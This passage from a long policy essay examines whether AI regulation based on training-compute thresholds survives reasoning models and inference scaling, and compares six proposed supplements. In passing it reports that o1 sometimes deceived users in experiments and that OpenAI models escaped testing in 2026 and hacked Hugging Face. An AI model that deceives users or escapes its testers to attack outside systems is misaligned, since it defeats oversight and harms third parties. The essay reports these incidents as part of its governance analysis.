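Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than its predecessors, may be an exception. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute, that training it took about 10^27 FLOP. He also speculated that larger or better pre-training accounted for much of its improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes him, points out that 10^27 FLOP would be roughly in line with the long-run trend. If Greenblatt is right, Mythos Preview used twice the training compute of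 Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in 2026 as the largest known training run.

These disclosures are relevant to how many models a compute threshold would cover. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected over 200 by 2030. It counted each base model once, regardless of how many versions the developer made.

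By July 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that three models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, with much less confidence, Claude Opus 4. Developers have since disclosed too little for a reliable count. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that threshold, so a total of 30 seems too high unless other companies were crossing it often, and a total of 10 seems more plausible.

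### How much went into reinforcement learning?

Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for the new kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute, the typical level before o1, to 100% in eight months. xAI released Grok 4 ten months after o1 and reportedly used about as much compute for the model's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training.

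The share of Grok 4's training compute that went to reinforcement learning is better known than the absolute amounts. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning used about 10^26 FLOP, while half of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 would be 2.5 × 10^26. Neither figure fits well with the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3 if xAI started from a base model whose pre-training used close to that much compute.

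A lot of this "training" is inference, since the model has to attempt each problem before anyone can score the attempt. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so inference is a quarter of the total if a developer trains once on everything the model generates. If the developer discards nine attempts out of ten and trains once on the rest, it uses 20N on generation for every 6N on training, and inference is 77% of the total.

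*Scaling Laws* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) explained that labs also discard many attempts when they make synthetic data. It reported that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to produce training data and feedback for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet. Ord similarly reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3.

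People disagree about whether this much reinforcement learning is a good use of compute. Ord argued in September 2025 that it is extremely inefficient for the most advanced models. A model gets a correction at every token in pre-training, but in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning it gets a single mark, right or wrong, for an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Grok 4 did not seem to improve much from an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, which Ord considered suggestive but inconclusive.

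His claim is compatible with Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, although the two appear to conflict. Epoch AI holds that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. When a company spends $2 million on post-training and $200 million on pre-training, tripling the first costs an extra $4 million and tripling the second costs an extra $400 million, so a dollar added to post-training buys at least 100 times as much improvement. Once a company spends equal amounts on both, as xAI reportedly did, tripling either one costs the same, and post-training loses that cost advantage.

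The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Greenblatt's view that pre-training drove the jump to Mythos Preview supports Ord, but Tillman (2026) argued in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that long chains of thought learned through reinforcement learning had probably sped up AI progress in general. Some recent models also keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. A lab can then train a model on short attempts that use little compute and get better results from long ones later. Ord compares what a model learns with the compute used by its training attempts, which would undervalue that kind of training. None of these arguments rests on a direct test, which would give one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning at full scale.

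### Research, training and users

Final training runs use a modest share of a leading developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025. It estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

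A shortage of chips does not explain why Anthropic's training runs were small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole fleet would perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

A growing share went to serving users. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Research and development used more of this compute than inference did in 2024, but the split was about even in 2025. Budget figures are consistent with that even split. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 total at around $17 billion. Half of that is close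 to the $9 billion projected for research.

Spending has kept rising since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The price of compute was falling, but usage rose faster, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that record investment was still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

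Newer chips are also better suited to running agents. To generate each token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, so the speed of its memory and of its links to other chips often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings, uses an index that accounts for these factors and reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones.

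Ord's scenario for inference at deployment is about compute per task, which none of these totals measures directly. A company's total can rise because more people use its products, and OpenAI had around a billion users by then. The spread of agents and Tillman's observation about long runs suggest that compute per task rose too, but the size of that increase can't be calculated from the totals.

Ord's two scenarios, more inference during training and more at deployment, both happened, and the assumption that pre-trained models would barely improve proved wrong. The growth of inference during training is clearest in Grok 4, where reinforcement learning compute rose from about 1% of the usual pre-training budget to roughly the same amount. Inference at deployment used about half of OpenAI's compute by 2025, though it is unclear how much of that came from more users and how much from longer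 tasks.

Labs now also use inference in a way that fits neither scenario neatly. OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents heavily, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of this usage, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. These agents don't serve the public, and much of what they write is code for research rather than data for training the next model.

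## Did reasoning models break rules based on training compute?

A week after OpenAI announced o1, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, suggested that the first era of AI regulation had ended. In Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, he argued that most rules for AI models, enacted or proposed, assumed that developers could make a model much more capable only by using a larger network and more training data, and that a model's training compute determines what it can do. Ball thought o1 had refuted the first assumption and complicated the second. He thought it unlikely that o1-preview or o1-mini had crossed the compute thresholds in the Executive Order, the AI Act or SB 1047, and he expected such thresholds to fail.

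In some ways o1-mini impressed him more than the larger model. It ran so fast that he suspected it was small enough, or nearly small enough, to run on consumer hardware, yet it beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME. A successor with dangerous coding skills might stay under every proposed threshold. Extending the rules to smaller models would burden many more developers, and extending them to inference would mean monitoring how everyone uses AI, which he opposed. He wanted laws about what people do with AI instead.

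Ball had disliked compute thresholds before o1, and he explained why a few weeks after its release in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses small models that have caught up with the large ones of a year or two earlier. By his account, models with 8 billion parameters were matching the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after GPT-4's release. Training small models to reason would make them stronger still.

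Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made a related argument six weeks before o1. A developer can improve a finished model by sampling many answers and keeping the best, by having it reason step by step, or by putting whole books in the prompt. None of these methods adds to the training FLOP. Hooker put the gains at 5 to 20 times, the same estimate Heim and Koessler cited, so they agreed on how much a count of training compute could miss. Heim and Koessler trusted later testing to catch it, but Hooker thought the link between compute and performance was changing too fast for any fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with under 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years.

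Hooker also found that one threshold was too broad. The biological model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the Executive Order's 10^23 limit for biological models by a factor of six, yet it seemed no more dangerous than its predecessors.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) worried that the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were all due to enact or revise laws on advanced AI that year, largely on the assumption that more pre-training was the way to better models. Caputo saw growing evidence that pre-training was reaching its limits, but it was still improving in late 2026. The objection to training-compute thresholds still holds if there is a second way to improve models that adds little to their training compute.

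### Dangerous objects and dangerous uses

Ord raised a more fundamental objection in February 2025, in an essay section headed "Breaking the strategy of AI governance via compute thresholds". He wrote that training-compute thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A regulator can examine an object once, before anyone uses it. With inference scaling, the same weights might be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous when someone spends 100,000 times the usual compute on one task. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not help much, because whether a model crossed it would then depend on how people used the model. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research, a tool built on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that threshold.

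The distinction matters less if extra inference stops helping at some point. The model itself then has a maximum ability that no user can exceed, so a regulator can keep a threshold on training compute but has to lower it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that inference can replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute on most tasks, so the threshold would have to be 10^24 FLOP to catch every model that could perform like one trained with 10^26.

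For mathematics and coding, where they put the figure at three to four orders of magnitude, the threshold would have to fall to 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. MIRI's proposed treaty would require approval and oversight for every training run above 10^22 FLOP, but it is a plan to halt the development of superintelligence. An ordinary regulator using that threshold would have to review many harmless models.

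### Was o1 really under every threshold?

Ball had to guess, because OpenAI had not published o1's training compute. Outsiders generally presume OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its analysis of OpenAI's spending uses a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI assumes the extra training that turned the base model into o1 took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

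The European count includes both stages. Using the central estimate for GPT-4o, o1's total is between 3.8 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Combining the low ends of both ranges gives just over 10^25, and combining the high ends gives 6.5 × 10^25. So Ball was probably right about the two American thresholds and wrong about the European one, at least for o1 and o1-preview. He was probably right about all three thresholds for o1-mini, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini reasoning models fell below 10^25.

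The American and European thresholds had different purposes. GPT-4 was already over 10^25 when the EU adopted that number. No model in use had reached 10^26, as Hooker pointed out, so the Executive Order's threshold was aimed at the next generation. Then o1 brought the kind of jump in ability people expected from a new generation, using at most about a third more training compute.

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compared o1 at its high reasoning setting with GPT-4o. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. They estimated that o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, using that 10% for more pre-training would have cut the loss by about half a percent.

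A threshold based on total FLOP weights both kinds of training equally. It can also leave out some compute. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, regulators typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an example from before the chatbot era, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. The count also omits the reward models that grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

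### The case for keeping a crude filter

In October 2024, the month after Newsom's veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds as a way to prepare for dangers that no model yet posed, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Under its scheme, which was much like Heim and Koessler's, regulators would test only the models above the threshold and restrict only those that proved dangerous, so the developer of a harmless model would face no burden beyond the tests. If a whole generation of models passed, regulators could raise the threshold.

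The alternatives to a training-compute threshold looked worse. Testing every new model would require thousands of evaluations, most of them pointless, and many startups could not afford them. Other measures, such as a model's number of users or its demonstrated impact, are available only after release.

Transformer accepted that models like o1 might increasingly fall below a training compute threshold. It suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or extending the rules to any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it admitted that the last idea was "a bit of a fudge". That idea would also lose some of the effort a threshold saves, because someone would have to test a model to find out whether it was that capable.

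Ball was closer to this position than his main conclusion suggests. He thought thresholds were a fine way to make sure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talked to the government, and that they reasonably described what those companies would train over the next couple of years. He objected to attaching costly duties to a threshold and expecting it to last.

How well the filter works depends on whether the strongest models still use a lot of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and concluded that thresholds remained viable. But Transformer's article had also relied on the claim that the leading language models were consistently those with the most training compute, and this stopped being true in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more training compute than most of its rivals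 but did not clearly outperform the best of them.

The two findings are compatible because they concern compute gaps of different sizes. Ruiloba Portilla sorted models by training compute into bands a factor of ten wide and averaged the best performers in each. Training compute separates a 10^24 model from a 10^25 model quite well. For a 10^26 threshold to be useful in 2025, training compute would have had to separate models at 4 × 10^25 from models at 1.5 × 10^26, and better training methods could easily outweigh a gap that small.

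### Why Ord changed his mind, partly

Ord published a revised version of his essay in October 2025 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler had written their defence of thresholds. The February abstract said that inference scaling would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by compute thresholds. The October version said it would "potentially undermine" such measures, and Ord changed the heading about breaking the strategy to begin with "Complicate". He removed the passage on objects and uses from that part of the essay. He kept the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27, but added that thresholds need not be abandoned.

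He gave two main reasons: models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the threshold, and inference techniques reach plateaus. He had mentioned plateaus in February, but mostly as an obstacle that the labs were quickly overcoming. By October he could also point to the EU's new Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under which developers were to take inference compute into account, and to the Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities.

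His first reason is a good one for a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous ability first appears. A small model using a lot of inference compute may match a large one using little, but the large model's owner can use more inference compute too, and will usually get there first. The reason is much less reassuring for a regulator who wants to find every model with the ability, because someone can still reach the same level later with a model below the threshold. In October, Ord added a similar warning to his discussion of stolen weights, saying that inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a chemical weapon.

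### Which models did the thresholds miss?

A regulator would presumably have wanted to examine models that were at or near the top in science, mathematics and coding at release, since those skills are behind most of the concern about weapons and hacking. Here is how some of those models compare with the two thresholds.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
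| o1 (2024) | 4 to 5 × 10^25 | probably | no |
| o1-mini (2024) | under 10^25 | probably not | no |
| o3 (announced December 2024) | under about 6 × 10^25 | probably | probably not |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.6 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | less than GPT-4.5, so perhaps under 6 × 10^25 | probably | probably not |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | at most 10^26, often much less | probably | no |
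| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | about 10^27 (a guess) | probably | probably |

The Executive Order's 10^26 training-compute threshold did badly because it would not have required a report on o1. OpenAI judged that o1 posed a moderate biological-weapons risk because it might give an expert some useful help, and in experiments the model would sometimes deceive users. As Ball noted, the gap made little practical difference that time because OpenAI had given the US AI Safety Institute early access anyway.

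GPT-5 is a harder case for defenders of training-compute thresholds. Transformer had suggested, as an example, a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected for GPT-5. Another hundredfold jump would have put GPT-5 at around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have fit that description. But GPT-5 was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, in which case the threshold would have missed the model it was meant to catch.

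In 2026, the same thing happened with many of Anthropic's models, including some that Anthropic said had pushed the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. If he is right, the threshold began to cover Anthropic's best models after missing several that had been among the best in the world.

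Reasoning only partly explains those misses. Better data and training recipes also let developers do more with each FLOP, so a fixed threshold would have missed increasingly capable models even if o1 had never existed.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP has a better record. It probably covered nearly all the leading American models, and its clearest miss is DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's reasoning training, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. That brings the total to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, though R1's benchmark scores were very similar to o1's. Inflection-2, a largely forgotten chatbot model from 2023, used nearly three times as much compute as R1 and is on Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

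R1 is a more serious miss than o1-mini. OpenAI had other models above 10^25, so a European regulator would have been dealing with the company anyway and could have asked about the small one. None of DeepSeek's models is among the 33 that Epoch AI identified up to mid-2025. The threshold would have given the regulator no reason to contact the company before R1 came out. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but by then anyone could download R1's weights. (The question was hypothetical in January 2025, because the Act's duties for such models did not begin until August.)

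More cases like R1 seem likely. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If Anthropic could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a developer following a few months later may not need that much either.

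Some failures of the law are harder to attribute to its compute threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's 2025 law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but had by then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the incident would be evidence against that threshold only if the models involved were trained with less compute. A law can also miss an incident because of how it defines the events a company must report.

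Lawmakers have nevertheless kept the training-compute thresholds. *Beyond Training*, a survey published in September 2026, found that training compute still triggered the duties in every threshold regime it examined, and that none attached a duty to inference.

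## What was proposed to supplement training-compute thresholds?

In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed six main ways to address the gap that reasoning models had exposed. Some would change how regulators count compute, while others would have them look at test results, a company's spending, or other measures instead. Most would keep the existing thresholds and add to them.

### Converting inference into training compute

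Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators count heavy inference as extra training. A regulator would calculate how far a model's inference compute per request exceeds the compute-optimal level, then convert the excess into the training compute it replaces. If that much extra training compute would have put the model over the threshold, the model would legally count as having crossed it.

Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, whose optimal inference compute is about 10^11 FLOP per request. The developer uses 10^15 instead. They describe this as three extra orders of magnitude, worth about two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model therefore counts as a 10^26 FLOP model and crosses the European threshold of 10^25.

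The increase is four orders of magnitude, but the error doesn't change their answer. On most tasks, they expect gains to level off once inference has replaced about two orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model still counts as 10^26. That is ten times the European threshold but only equal to the American one, which applied to models above 10^26. In mathematics and coding, where they expect gains to continue longer, four orders of magnitude of inference would replace about 2.4 to 2.7 of training. The same model would then count as 2.5 to 4.6 × 10^26 and cross both thresholds. Because a general-purpose model does all of these tasks, a regulator would have to choose which ones to base the conversion on.

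The very low baseline is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. For a compute-optimal model of this size, 10^15 FLOP is enough to generate only about 5,600 tokens, 11 times as many as in a plain 500-token answer. If the regulator used the plain answer as the baseline and applied Ord's exchange rate, the model would count as about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the European threshold.

Almost any model that answers in full paragraphs already uses three orders of magnitude more inference compute than the baseline as written. The rule would therefore in effect lower the European threshold to about 10^23, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves counted hundreds of models above that level. A workable version would have to use the compute needed for an ordinary answer as its baseline.

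Companies already collect much of the data such a rule needs. *Beyond Training* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all record the tokens used in each request and can report reasoning tokens separately. But nobody keeps such records for a regulator when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Counting by request also misses repeated attempts, because someone can send a problem 10,000 times and keep the answer that passes a test, and each request will look ordinary.

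Pistillo and Villalobos themselves questioned whether developers would avoid a threshold this way, since it makes every use of the model more expensive. That expense is more likely to deter developers of products with millions of users than someone with a few valuable problems to solve. They also doubted that regulators could enforce the rule in mathematics and coding, where a regulator with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would have to monitor how people used models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP.

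### A lower threshold for reasoning models

In October 2025 Ord described a rule with two pre-training thresholds. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remain, and a lower one, such as 10^24, would apply to models that developers had post-trained for high-inference use. A regulator could apply the rule without measuring inference, because it depends only on how much pre-training a model had and what kind of post-training followed, and both facts are available before release.

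The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1. By the estimates that Ruiloba Portilla used, it would also cover gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but not gpt-oss-20b, at 5.5 × 10^23. The extra work looks manageable, because at the end of 2024 Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP, compared with fewer than 20 above 10^25.

Ord himself objected that the rule would blur a clear line. "High-inference" has no natural boundary. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 practically every frontier company had copied o1's approach. The high-inference condition would therefore exclude few new models from those companies, and the rule would work much like a flat threshold of 10^24.

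It would also miss models that nobody had trained to reason, including those that Brown and colleagues improved only by running them thousands of times. A developer could also release a base model and leave the reasoning training to somebody else.

MIRI's proposed treaty, as Ruiloba Portilla describes it, avoids the vague wording by prohibiting post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, whatever their purpose. R1's reasoning training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about six times the limit. Even the lowest estimate for o1's extra training, 1% of its base model's training compute, is about four times the limit if the base model was GPT-4o. An ordinary regulator would more likely require a report on runs above such a threshold than prohibit them.

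### Counting all of the training

A regulator could keep the existing thresholds but count more of the compute used to develop a model. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The European count already includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but the Executive Order didn't specify whether to include them.

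Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it used more than 15% as much compute as the original training. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, since most of it uses very little compute and Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. Under the scaling law they used, 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation.

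The effect on coverage would be small. A 15% addition would take a model to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if its original training had used at least about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. They suggest that the rule would extend coverage to models of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but adding 15% to that gives only 1.7 × 10^25.

Reasoning training also broke the assumption behind the 15% figure, that a small amount of extra compute brings a small gain in ability. The extra training that produced o1 probably used too little compute to reach 15%, so the rule would not have applied to it. Yet Ruiloba Portilla notes that on some science and mathematics tests, training a model to reason improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

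For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators either cover every "student" model whose "teacher" was above the threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower to all distilled models. The tenfold figure is rough, since the savings they cite range from 60% of the compute to a factor of 50.

Covering every model distilled from another would bring in some very small developers. A team of six, for example, developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's outputs. But if the threshold ignores the compute used to train the original model, a company can train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

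*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data preparation, and discarded versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded versions and repeated computation, which Casper and colleagues saw as a loophole. They pointed to DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported that it cost under $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of a reasoning model whose outputs helped train it.

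Their main exemptions were for work done only to reduce risks to society, and for models and data that others had released openly. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that a regulator could audit. They also wanted separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a company can spend less money but use much more compute by generating data with a model instead of paying people to write it.

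The exemption for open models leaves a large gap. To stop a company from releasing a half-finished model and then building on it as an exempt open model, Casper and colleagues suggested counting the compute used for anything the same developer had released in about the previous six months. But a different company could still take DeepSeek's open base model, repeat R1's reasoning training, and report only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

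Ball and Ramakrishnan listed cases that are harder to settle. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice? If a model goes on learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute? If a covered model discovers a better design, is a new model that uses the design also covered? They thought lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American states and foreign governments still differed on key definitions and on scope.

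Checking a developer's figures may get harder too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation on the chips, but the patterns may converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference.

Counting training compute more fully would make the most difference for distilled models and for models trained with as much reinforcement learning as Grok 4. It would not have put o1 above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since even the highest estimate of o1's total training compute is below that.

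### Testing for capabilities at a stated budget

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much compute went into it. Ord suggested that regulators rely more on such tests, provided that the testers assume a large inference budget.

The rule has to include the testing budget because a model has no single level of ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who allows ten attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, and will probably conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who allows 1,000 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 63% chance of success. A law that covers any model "able to break into a hardened network" must therefore state how many attempts, how many tokens and which tools the tester must allow. Otherwise, a company could test its model at a lower effort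 level than the one it sells.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposed that the provider declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, the provider would also keep the model's written reasoning for auditors. A regulator could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and usage logs.

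A limit on each call is not enough for agents, which may make hundreds of calls in one task, so the rule would need a budget for the whole task. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a hacking agent that looks harmless in a single call but can probe a network repeatedly. For open-weight models, the developer can only publish a recommended budget, because it does not control the machines that run them.

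For those models, the better budget is what a determined attacker could afford, which changes fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests was falling 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a more cautious calculation. At those rates, work that costs $1 million today would cost between $14,000 and $37,000 a year from now. A dollar budget fixed in law would soon be far too small.

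Large budgets also make testing expensive. Repeating o3's 1,024 attempts on each of 100 ARC-AGI puzzles would cost about $456,000 at ARC Prize's later price. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores often fell at the largest budget, so testers would need to try several budgets and use the best result.

Ball and Ramakrishnan opposed capability triggers for reasons that a stated budget doesn't address. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a danger brings new legal duties, a company has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan were open to a cautious use of capability triggers for models that clearly showed highly dangerous abilities, but not to using them to decide whom the law covers.

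A fairly simple remedy for the incentive problem is to base the obligation to test on something other than capability, as Heim and Koessler did with training compute. A capability trigger works better as a second step after that initial trigger than as a replacement for it.

### Regulating the company

In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that build the most advanced models as an alternative to training-compute thresholds. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator would measure spending from company accounts. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or cover any company that had trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP.

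Such a law does not have to define what counts as a new model. A company could regularly report any major new capability in the systems it was training, storing or running, including small models and groups of small models working together. The law could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Inference scaling strengthens the comparison, because a company can make a released model more capable just by letting it reason for longer.

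The $1 billion figure would have covered several developers whose models the 10^26 threshold missed. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, the year it released o1. Even if only a tenth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending went to research, its research spending would have passed $1 billion within about two quarters at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thought evasion would be obvious because there were so few frontier developers.

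They proposed less for dangerous models from smaller companies. A $1 billion spending trigger could well have missed DeepSeek, though the company's reported figure for V3 doesn't show how much it spent in a year. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they wrote, governments might consider strict limits on owning and using powerful models, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They preferred heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Company-based rules are therefore much better suited to detecting when an ability first appears than to tracking its spread.

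### Watching data or total compute

Caputo looked for another input that regulators could track as they had tracked large pre-training runs. One option was data, which could trigger duties or be controlled as a resource. Another was to count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, with cloud providers reporting customers who spent heavily on inference. Caputo worried that such measures might be too intrusive and might not work.

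Data matters, but the gains that Dwarkesh Patel and Han measured came from its quality, which a regulator can't judge by counting tokens. Data is also easy to copy, and a company that runs short can use inference to generate more.

Total compute has a different weakness. It grows with every user a model serves, without the model becoming any more capable. Someone who used the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to make 10,000 attempts at one problem, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning in each, would need only 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed could perform in under a day. Reports of heavy spending would reveal large numbers of agents, but probably not a project of that size.

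Cloud providers would also find inference harder to check than training. *Beyond Training* points out that a training customer is usually a large, identifiable company that books a long job. Inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, often sent by software, and inspecting them intrudes much more on people's privacy.

The six proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Clarity | Cost | Coverage | Ease of avoidance |
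|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert inference into training compute | Low: the answer depends on the baseline and the task | High: regulators must follow how people use models | Hosted models that use a lot of inference per request | Easy: send many small requests or run an open-weight model |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Medium: "high-inference" is vague | Moderate: up to about twice as many developers | Models like R1, but not the smallest reasoning models | Fairly easy: leave the reasoning training to others |
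| Count all training | Medium: many borderline cases | Moderate: itemised accounts and audits | Distilled and heavily post-trained models, but not inference by users | Hard with full accounts, easy for those who start from an open model |
| Capability tests at a stated budget | High for the test, low for what counts as dangerous | High: large budgets and frequent updates | Models of any size, if someone tests them | Easy unless another rule requires the tests |
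| Regulate the company | High: a spending figure | Low for regulators: few companies | Everything the largest developers do, but not smaller ones | Hard for large companies |
| Watch data or total compute | Low: neither measures ability well | High, and intrusive | Large-scale use, but not small dangerous projects | Easy: spread the work across providers or use private hardware |

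## What did lawmakers do about inference compute in 2025 and 2026?

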